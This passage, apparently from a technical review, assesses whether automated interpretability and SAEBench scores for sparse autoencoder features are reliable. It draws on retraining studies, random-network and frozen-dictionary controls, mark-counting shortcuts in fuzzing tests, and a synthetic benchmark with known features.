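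These caveats do not make a ranking based on ten or twenty passages reliable, but they do mean that the exact reliabilities are specific to this set-up. A tester using a different set-up should measure them again, which is why van der Ben and colleagues put a stability measure on their reporting checklist.

### When judges agree

Jin and colleagues' study seems to contradict these results. Scores from its two judges, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, had correlations above 0.8. Changing the judge moved each design's average score by less than 0.01, and the ranking of the five designs stayed the same.

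Jin and colleagues changed the judge but do not describe drawing new passages, while van der Ben and colleagues kept the judge fixed. Close agreement between judges on the same passages is not evidence that a feature would score as well on different passages. Detection scores were also stable in van der Ben and colleagues' study when only the wording of the explanation changed.

Agreement between judges rules out the possibility that the scores depend on the quirks of a single model, though less firmly when both models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. Jin and colleagues also asked three people to do the task for 30 features, with 15 test passages each. Their scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86. The people wrote their own explanations before making predictions, so these lower figures reflect differences in the explanations as well as in the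 judging.

### Training the dictionary again

Even a perfectly repeatable score applies to one dictionary, and another training run may not produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 32,000 units each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

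The researchers compared the dictionaries by pairing each unit in one with a unit in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They did the pairing twice, once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less).

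Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

Features that reappeared in more dictionaries had higher detection scores on average, but a high score did not guarantee that a feature would reappear. One feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had an explanation that scored 0.865. Its closest available partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of about 0.10 and an explanation about characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the citation feature.

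Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Position*. They argue that researchers should treat consistency between training runs as a basic requirement, partly because researchers could then reuse explanations instead of starting again with every dictionary. With suitable design and training choices, they reached a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active units per token.

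Song and colleagues' 0.80 is an average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of features above a similarity threshold. If 60% of features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would count as shared. The papers also disagree about which design is more consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK was much more consistent than a standard SAE on synthetic data, while Paulo and Belrose found that on GPT-2, SAEs with the older sparsity penalty had more features in common than TopK SAEs did.

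Song and colleagues also give a theorem that TopK dictionaries should agree. It assumes perfect reconstruction and a special set of training examples, whose number grows very quickly with dictionary size. For their synthetic test, which had 16 features, three active at a time, the theorem requires 940,800 examples, and they used 50,000. The dictionaries still agreed closely, so the condition is stricter than necessary, but the theorem guarantees nothing for a real dictionary with thousands of units.

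The features that fail to reappear may matter less than we would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 dictionaries trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most features came back either nearly every time or almost never. The paper reports that removing unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed. The unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of activation space, which each run seems to divide up differently.

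A dictionary's average interpretability score does not show whether its features would reappear in another dictionary. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with references trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features in the 5-million-token dictionary closely matched the reference, compared with 29% in the 50-million-token dictionary. Yet automated interpretability scores showed no consistent trend with the amount of data, and dictionaries trained on less data often scored higher than the reference.

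Before claiming that a model has a feature for Supreme Court citations, a researcher should at least retrain the SAE and check that the feature reappears. Even a feature that reappears every time may not be a true one, because the sparsity penalty can favour the same wrong unit in every run, as it could with unit C in the toy dictionary.

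## Whether random features or blind rules earn the same score

A reproducible score is still weak evidence if something worthless would get the same score. Researchers have tested for this with null controls, which remove what the model learned in training, what the dictionary learned, or the judge's access to the right explanation.

### Saliency maps as a precedent

The idea is older than SAEs. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision, and researchers used to judge these maps largely by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and checked whether the maps changed. A map that reflects what the model learned has to change. For example, the simplest explanation of a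 model that computes $3x_1 + 5x_2$ is its sensitivity to each input, (3, 5), which changes when the weights do.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested classifiers trained on images with shuffled labels. These classifiers memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If the explanation for a medical scan stays the same when the classifier is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have been explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

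Plain gradients and GradCAM passed these tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because they drew almost the same maps whatever the weights were. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model or training data. A bird classifier could plausibly rely on a bird's outline, so looking at the maps was a poor way to check them.

Later papers complicated this verdict. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained model and both objects for the random one, so it passed the randomisation test on this task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that maps of pure noise also pass the test easily. A method can therefore fail because of the images the tester chose, and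 passing doesn't show that it is useful.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

The closest equivalent for SAEs is to train a dictionary on a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

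- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the input)
- a noise control, which was the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of the embedding every time a token appeared

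Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features from each dictionary. The same model then judged whether marked tokens fit each explanation, a test called fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Most measures of reconstruction showed a similar pattern.

The noise control matters here because it shows that the test can give a low score when there is nothing to find. The randomised models evidently did contain something. A network with random weights still receives real text, and "grams" enters it as the same list of numbers each time. Heap and colleagues show with a simplified case why this information can survive. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions out of many, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

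$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a sum of the same few causes along new directions. An SAE trained on the result could still find a unit for "grams", and a judge with the explanation "the word grams" would predict its activity very well. The explanation would be correct, although the model had learned nothing about grams.

Such units are less interesting than the recipe feature, which responds to quantities in instructions and not to one word. To look for this difference, Heap and colleagues measured how a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If a share $p_t$ of the activity falls on token $t$, the entropy is

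$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature active only on "grams" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from early layers to late ones, as expected if later features respond to more general things. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and did not rise like this. This simple measure based on token counts therefore showed a difference that the interpretability score did not. But entropy does not measure quality, since the noise control also had consistently high entropy because its features were active on many unrelated tokens.

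The interpretability score did separate trained from random models at smaller sizes. Randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in a one-layer model. The gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also mention work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest language is unusual because its concepts are rare and already line up with words, which is less true of useful chess concepts such as a fork.

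A high average score for a language model's features is poor evidence that the model computes anything interesting, since much of the score may come from the text itself. But Heap and colleagues add that SAEs trained on real models may still capture more than those trained on random models.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Another kind of control keeps the trained model and makes the dictionary worse. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features consistently beat the baselines on automated interpretability, even when the test used only randomly chosen passages. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder comparison by randomising only part of each SAE, either the encoder (which decides when units are active) or the decoder (which holds their directions), and training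 the rest as usual. Their three baselines were:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions are random and never change
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions start random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values
- a frozen encoder, where each unit's activity comes from a random direction and training can adjust only the threshold for becoming active

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on reconstruction and three other measures. The interpretability test was a form of detection with 50 active and 50 inactive passages per feature, so guessing scores 0.5. Probing picks the single unit whose average activity best separates texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, then measures how well that unit classifies new texts. Causal editing copies some units' activity from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan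 but still say that Parisians speak French.

The headline results compare full training with whichever baseline did best on each measure. The best baseline scored 0.87 against 0.90 for full training on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The table shows averages over three training runs for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on Gemma 2 2B.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
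|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on editing, and its raw editing score understates the gap. That score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder achieved only about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement. At a later layer of the same model, every dictionary, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the editing test could hardly distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones there.

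"Match" is also too strong for the comparison as a whole. Across two models and three layers, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and it was better in all 30 on variance explained. With only three runs of each dictionary, the remaining probing and editing comparisons are compatible with a real but modest difference.

Even so, the gaps are smaller than one would expect if these measures mainly depended on finding the right directions. For probing, Korznikov and colleagues point to the size of the dictionary. It has 73,728 units, and the tester picks the best one for each concept, so some unit is likely to correlate with the concept by chance.

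### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is the baseline that came closest on interpretability and editing, and it is also the least random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $w_0$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose $u$. If it points $u$ at a true feature, the unit's direction will have a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 1/48, or 0.02. The "random" directions can therefore get almost thirty times closer to a true feature than chance would bring them.

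Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any given true direction lies within the region a soft-frozen dictionary's units can reach. They conclude that the dictionary has essentially no chance of containing that direction. This is correct if reaching a feature means matching it exactly, but a unit can be useful without an exact match.

Their better reply is an experiment that raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which shrinks the free part from 0.6 to about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, while the variance explained dropped from 0.785 to 0.691. So most of the performance remains when the directions can change much less. However, a free part of 0.31 is still about fifteen times the typical chance cosine, and the experiment did not cover the interpretability score.

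A more basic objection applies for anyone interested in context identification. These tests measure when a unit is active, which depends on the encoder, and both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. Randomising the decoder removes something the tests barely measure. A high interpretability score for such a dictionary suggests that an encoder can learn sensible contexts without good decoder directions, not that random contexts score well.

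The frozen encoder is the proper control, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, so the score does reflect whether an encoder has been trained. But 30% is a lot for random directions with adjustable thresholds, and the best of them look meaningful when someone reads their top passages. Korznikov and colleagues show examples from the frozen encoder and the soft-frozen decoder with descriptions such as "terms related to measurements and quantities", which would also fit the recipe feature. A researcher could find a few convincing features to show in either a fully trained dictionary or one of these frozen variants.

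### A test with known answers

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 true features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct numbers of total and active units. They counted a true feature as found if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some unit's direction.

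When all features were equally common, two leading SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, they explained 71% of the variance. BatchTopK found 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU found 225 (7%), almost all of them among the most common. The SAEs rebuilt the activations fairly well from the wrong features, as unit C did in the toy dictionary.

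This test was hard because even someone who knew all the true directions would struggle to tell from simple readouts along them which features were present. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1. If 20 features are active at a strength of about 1, a readout along the direction of an inactive feature picks up interference of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$. By chance, around 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would look at least as active as a typical active one.

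But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because TopK, one of the four designs tested, did much better than the others on the synthetic data. It also recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, a larger synthetic benchmark whose features are correlated. Its advantage did not carry over to Gemma 2, where partly frozen TopK dictionaries again scored almost as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success is an artefact of the simplified data. They may be right, but their conclusion assumes that better features would have shown up in the scores on Gemma, and the rest of their paper gives reasons to doubt this.

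### Rules that never read the explanation

The remaining control keeps the model and the dictionary but removes the explanation. In a fuzzing test, a judge given no information about what a feature responds to should score 0.5. Chen found that a rule using only the count of marked tokens can score far higher on Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs.

The cause is how the program places the marks. In a passage that activates the feature, it marks every token whose activity is at least 30% of the passage's peak. Other passages have no activity to go by, so it marks a fixed number of tokens, $n$, in each. $n$ is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, including those below the 30% threshold, rounded up. Suppose the recipe feature is active on four tokens in each activating passage, but only two reach 30% of the peak. Activating passages then have two marks and the others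 have four, so counting the marks is enough to get every answer right.

In the real data from 500 features of GPT-2 small, activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and the others had 3.6. A rule that answers "yes" unless a passage has exactly $n$ marks achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges, which had read the explanations. The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplies $n$, which the program calculates from the feature's recorded activity. A version that uses only the unlabelled marks, and answers "yes" to any passage with fewer marks than the highest count in the run, scored 0.905. On 500 fresh features, it scored 0.902 and the judges scored 0.844. Newer runs for a Gemma model had too little data to show whether this version beats the judges.

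How well any such rule can do follows from a short calculation. Let $s$ be what the rule reads, such as the number of marks, and let $p_+(s)$ and $p_-(s)$ be the shares of activating and non-activating passages with that value. If the rule answers "yes" with probability $g(s)$, its balanced accuracy is

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_s g(s)\,p_+(s) + 1 - \sum_s g(s)\,p_-(s)\Big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \sum_s g(s)\,\big[p_+(s) - p_-(s)\big]\Big)$$

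The last sum is as large as possible when the rule answers "yes" exactly where $p_+(s)$ is greater than $p_-(s)$. It then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. Hence

$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV}), \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |p_+(s) - p_-(s)|$$

Suppose 50% of activating passages have one mark, 30% have two and 20% have three, and all non-activating passages have three. The distance is ½(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.8, so the best rule, which answers "yes" to passages with one or two marks, scores 0.9. If both kinds of passage have the same distribution of marks, the distance is zero and every rule of this kind scores 0.5.

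In other tests, the position of a token or the order of the passages gives away answers. In 91.3% of the activating GPT-2 passages, the peak is on the ninth of the 17 tokens. A simulation that predicts activity only on that token has an average correlation of 0.732 with the recorded activity. OpenAI's original files for neurons list the five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five passages and none in the rest gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which used the explanations and did not see the order. SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so counting marks doesn't help there.

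### Whether judges use these shortcuts

Judges don't necessarily use a shortcut that exists in the data. Chen rebuilt the GPT-2 tests by giving each non-activating passage the marks of an activating passage of the same length. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, as the calculation predicts. Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001 from its original 0.861, so it seems to have judged the original items by their words. The evidence is less clear for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token was unmarked. It may have used that position as a cue, or these passages may be harder to judge, although Llama's acceptance rate fell by less than 4 points on the same passages.

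A more direct check is to give the judge another feature's explanation. Chen did this with new 64-token passages in which the peak could be anywhere. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, Jev's simulated activity had an average correlation with the recorded activity of 0.331 when Jev was given the right explanation and 0.013 when it was given another feature's. The corresponding correlations for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, were 0.194 and 0.019. Almost the whole score depends on having the right explanation, so the control succeeded.

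The score still depended heavily on the passages used. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored passages and 0.331 on the new ones, and a follow-up experiment traced the gap to passage length rather than the position of the peak. A simulation score of 0.45 could therefore be good or mediocre, depending on the passages.

Feature rankings may be reliable even if the scores themselves are not, because a shortcut that helps every feature equally leaves their order unchanged. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the stored and new passages, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test that Chen had specified in advance did not show that the position of the peak changed their order. But when Chen planted a position cue, the scores rose and the ranking hardly changed, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a real reordering.

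Chen also compared two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B whose published fuzzing scores differ by 0.03. Removing the giveaway marks changed the gap by only 0.004, but the judge in this experiment had not reproduced the published difference even before the marks were removed. Chen concludes that published orderings "are not shown to be wrong", which is fair but much weaker than showing that they are right.

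### What a failed control implies

A null control compares how often real and worthless features earn a given score. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a feature is real, meaning that it reflects something the model learned. If 90% of real features and 85% of worthless ones pass a test, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.85, or 1.06, and raises the probability to 51%. If only 30% of worthless features pass, the odds triple and the probability rises to 75%. When a control fails because worthless features pass nearly as often as real ones, the probability stays about where it was rather than dropping to zero.

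Randomness is less of a problem for capability benchmarks. A language model with random weights would get about 25% on a test with four options, so a score of 90% clearly reflects training. But blind rules are a problem for some of these benchmarks too. Chen cites earlier tests of language understanding that asked whether one sentence follows from another, where a program could often guess the answer from the second sentence alone.

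A meaningful feature can score badly because the judge is unable to do the test. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* used intruder detection, the odd-one-out test, with stretches of a protein's amino acid chain as the passages. To check that the judge could do the task, the researchers tried it on 20 features known to mark a single amino acid. The judge's accuracy was 0.17, slightly worse than guessing, when it could write only 16 tokens, and 0.97 when it could write 512. Without this positive control, the researchers might have blamed the features for low scores caused by the token limit.

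Over 5,640 trials, a blind rule that looked only at which amino acids were highlighted found the intruder 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the judge and 20% for guessing. Of the 17 features that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with the rule. The judge was probably choosing in much the same way, partly because its instructions were to start from the identity of the residues.

Passing the test was therefore little evidence that a feature responds to more than a type of amino acid, which is a legitimate thing to respond to but less than biologists hope for. To look for more, the researchers had a language model describe each of the 17 features from its activating examples, and checked the descriptions against a database of known protein sites. They counted only residues of the right type, so amino acid identity could not produce a match. The descriptions' claims about context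 held up for 11 of the 16 features where the researchers could test them. One feature responded to the amino acid histidine in a particular three-residue pattern. It found 9 of the 23 examples of the pattern in the data, and in proteins containing the pattern it was never active on any other histidine. The intruder test could not have revealed this, because a judge could pass it just by noticing the histidines. The researchers recommend choosing intruders with the same highlighted amino acids, so that a judge has to use the context.

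## Testing the scores against features that are known

A null control shows whether worthless features can earn a high score, but not whether good features score higher than mediocre ones. Testing that requires dictionaries of known quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used synthetic data to get such dictionaries and checked several SAEBench scores against them. It left out automated interpretability because of how the method works.

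### What SAEBench's other scores reward

SAEBench has seven scores besides automated interpretability. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the rebuilt activation replaces the original one:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction error, $H^*$ is its error with the rebuilt activation, and $H_0$ is its error with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 7.0, the score is 4.8/5, or 0.96. Testers read the score together with the average number of active units, because rebuilding the activation is easier when more units are active.

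Sparse probing gives a high score to a dictionary that has one or very few units for a human-labelled concept. It works like the probing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, except that the tester can also train a simple classifier on the best two or five units. SAEBench has 35 such tasks, including recognising a person's profession from a biography.

The absorption score penalises general units that stay inactive where a more specific unit activates instead, as when a unit for words starting with S misses "short". The tester trains a classifier to find the direction that marks a word's first letter, then measures the share of the dictionary's contribution along that direction that comes from units other than the main ones for the letter. If the S unit contributes 1 and a unit for "short" contributes 3, absorption on that word is 0.75.

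RAVEL tests whether editing a model's activations can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city. A dictionary scores higher if it represents a city's country and language in different units.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a biased classifier. The tester trains it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender instead of profession. The tester then sets the units most closely tied to gender to zero and tries the classifier on a balanced mix of people:

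$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

$A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the accuracies before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these accuracies are 0.65, 0.77 and 0.95, SCR is 0.12/0.30, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each class, such as each of five professions. The tester removes the units most closely tied to dentists, then compares the dentist classifier's drop in accuracy with the average drop for the others. If the dentist classifier loses 10 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.08. A dictionary scores higher on both SCR and TPP when it keeps each concept in its own small group of units. The remaining score tests whether changing a few units can remove a model's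 knowledge of dangerous biology without affecting anything else.

Which dictionaries rank best depends on which of these scores is used. The clearest case is the Matryoshka design, which trains nested parts of the dictionary, such as the first 128 units and the first 512, to each reconstruct the activation on its own. The smaller parts must do this without specialised units, which encourages the early units to cover general concepts. Karvonen and colleagues found that, at typical sparsity levels, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight scores (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), although TopK and BatchTopK reconstructed activations better.

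As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 units, reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved, but absorption got worse and SCR fell for most designs other than Matryoshka. Choosing a dictionary by reconstruction would therefore often give a different result from choosing by SCR. Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the scores into one number because any weighting would be arbitrary, but researchers who keep them separate still have to decide which to rely on when they conflict.

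### Scoring one dictionary five times

Chanin audited automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin first computed each score five times on the same published dictionary of about 65,000 units for Gemma 2 2B, with a different random seed each time.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
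| sae-probes, one unit | 0.763 | 0.001 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one unit | 0.722 | 0.009 |
| SCR, ten units removed | 0.174 | 0.008 |
| TPP, ten units removed | 0.025 | 0.010 |

The average automated interpretability score, 0.839 over 1,000 features, varies little between runs. A model that gets 84% on a 1,000-question capability benchmark has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, three times the standard deviation of the interpretability average when Chanin drew new features for each run. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 features every time, the standard deviation fell to 0.002. But a stable average is little evidence about the score of any individual feature.

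TPP with ten units removed is nearly useless for a single comparison, because its standard deviation is 39% of its average. The overall RAVEL score varies less than the two scores it combines, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the others. Those two scores each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, so they must have moved in opposite directions and almost cancelled out.

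### Scoring dictionaries as they train

A dictionary should normally get better as it trains, so a good score should rise too. Chanin trained four deliberately different dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored each one 28 times over 1.5 billion tokens of training. Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score all improved.

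SCR and TPP did less well. With 50 or more units removed, both scores fell as training went on for all four dictionaries. With ten units removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, TPP rose for all four, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries. Chanin's summary that TPP gets worse with training is therefore true only at the larger settings. Karvonen and colleagues had focused on 20 units and warned that their comparisons between designs no longer held at 500.

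Chanin also says that the declines imply an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. That goes a little too far, because the analysis leaves out the untrained starting point and the first part of training. A defender of SCR could also argue that longer training does make dictionaries worse at separating concepts. Nobody can rule this out on a real model, where the dictionary's true quality is unknown.

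Automated interpretability scores rose with training but did not clearly separate the four dictionaries. The spread between dictionaries was 1.8 times the score's typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 5 to 7 times for sae-probes and about 14 times for reconstruction error.

Researchers more often compare close variants of one design, so Chanin also trained four Matryoshka dictionaries that differed in a single setting, with three training runs of each. For each of 34 scores (many of them the same test at different settings), Chanin calculated how much of the variation came from the variant, the training run and the checkpoint. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in 1,000 tries. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error and the share of units that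 are alive. The other three were RAVEL's combined score and the sae-probes scores with one and five units.

The variant accounted for 16% of the variation in automated interpretability scores. Noise alone would rarely produce that much, so the scores probably reflect some difference between variants. Some of the remaining 84% may have been real improvement during training, which this calculation counts as noise.

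The scores may have been too noisy to detect real differences, or the four variants may have been about equally good. Reconstruction error ranked the variants in the same order in all three runs, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because better reconstruction need not mean better features. Nine of the 34 scores ranked a different variant first in each run. About 13 would be expected to do so by chance, since three random choices among four variants would all differ 37.5% of the time.

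### A model with 16,384 known features

To find out which scores track quality, Chanin used a synthetic model from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*. It is a program that generates activations from 16,384 known features, each with its own direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. For every sample, the program decides which features are present, gives each a random strength $c_i$, and adds them up with a constant offset $b$:

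$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

About 34 features are present at a time. Some are hundreds of times more common than others, and 10,880 of them belong to 128 family trees. In a tree, a feature can be present only if its parent is, and at most one of four siblings can be present, just as a golden retriever is always a dog and never also a poodle. Researchers train dictionaries of 4,096 units on these activations without giving them the directions. They make the dictionaries too small to hold every feature because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that dictionaries for real language models are also too small.

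Two measures compare a trained dictionary with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each unit with a different true feature so that the directions match as well as possible overall, then averages the cosines:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{paired}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of unit $j$ and $n$ is the number of pairs. Suppose one unit has cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 with true features A and B, and another has cosines of 0.8 and 0.2. Giving A to the first unit and B to the second yields an average of 0.55. The opposite pairing yields 0.75, so the MCC is 0.75.

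The other measure, F1, asks whether units are active at the right times. It treats each unit as a detector for the true feature it matches best and combines precision $P$ with recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a unit is active on 100 samples, 80 of which contain its feature, and the feature is present in 160 samples altogether, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. A dictionary's score is the average over its units.

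Matryoshka dictionaries had the best MCC and F1 here despite poor reconstruction, which fits the SAEBench results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, which Korznikov and colleagues found to be ahead on the same benchmark. The best Matryoshka dictionary reached an F1 of only about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct labels averaged 0.97.

Reconstruction was most misleading for Matching Pursuit, a design that picks units one at a time, choosing each to fit what the earlier ones left over. This design reconstructed activations best but scored poorly on MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but the features it learned got worse. It apparently used the overlap to fit the activations with the wrong features.

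### Which scores track the truth

Chanin scored 35 trained dictionaries (five designs at seven levels of sparsity) on synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is present, or whether a combination of two or three features is. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC.

| Score | Few units | More units | Most units |
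|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4 or 16 units) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, mixed combinations (1, 4 or 16 units) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 units removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 units removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The combinations in the second row include both features common enough for the dictionary to have learned and features too rare for that. Sparse probing tracks MCC fairly well in both rows, but it saturates, as older capability benchmarks do. With 16 units, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained dictionary, even though the dictionaries' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

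TPP is unrelated to MCC when ten units are removed. It tracks MCC when 500 are removed, but that is one of the settings where TPP fell during training on the real model. It also tracked MCC at least as well on a control task about rare features that the dictionaries were not expected to contain, so it was probably not measuring how cleanly units separate the features they represent.

Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the 4,096 most common true features, with their exact activities. With ten units removed, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries, although the score looks acceptable when only the trained dictionaries are compared. The equivalent on a capability benchmark would be an answer key scoring below nearly a third of the models. One reason may be that a perfect dictionary keeps the unwanted feature in one or two units, so removing ten would also remove eight or nine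 that the classifier might need. This would help explain why the correlation turns negative when the tester removes more units.

Across variants of the synthetic model, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Chanin thinks noise in the choice of tasks can't explain so wide a range. But each variant had only five trained dictionaries, and a rank correlation over five items varies widely by chance. The result for the perfect dictionary is therefore stronger evidence against SCR.

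Sparse probing tracked F1 much less well than it tracked MCC. With 16 units and single features, its correlation with F1 was −0.22. This is probably because the probe can set its own threshold for each unit, so the score doesn't penalize units that are active too often. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in context identification, because F1 is the measure of whether units are active in the right contexts.

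### Why automated interpretability escaped the test

Nobody can run automated interpretability on these dictionaries, although it would be a natural candidate for tracking F1. A synthetic feature is only a direction and a rule for when it is present, so an explainer has no passages to read and no meaning to describe. RAVEL won't work on them either, because it needs a real language model that has learned facts about places such as Paris. The 0.839 that repeats so well on Gemma therefore has no counterpart that anyone has checked against known features in this way.

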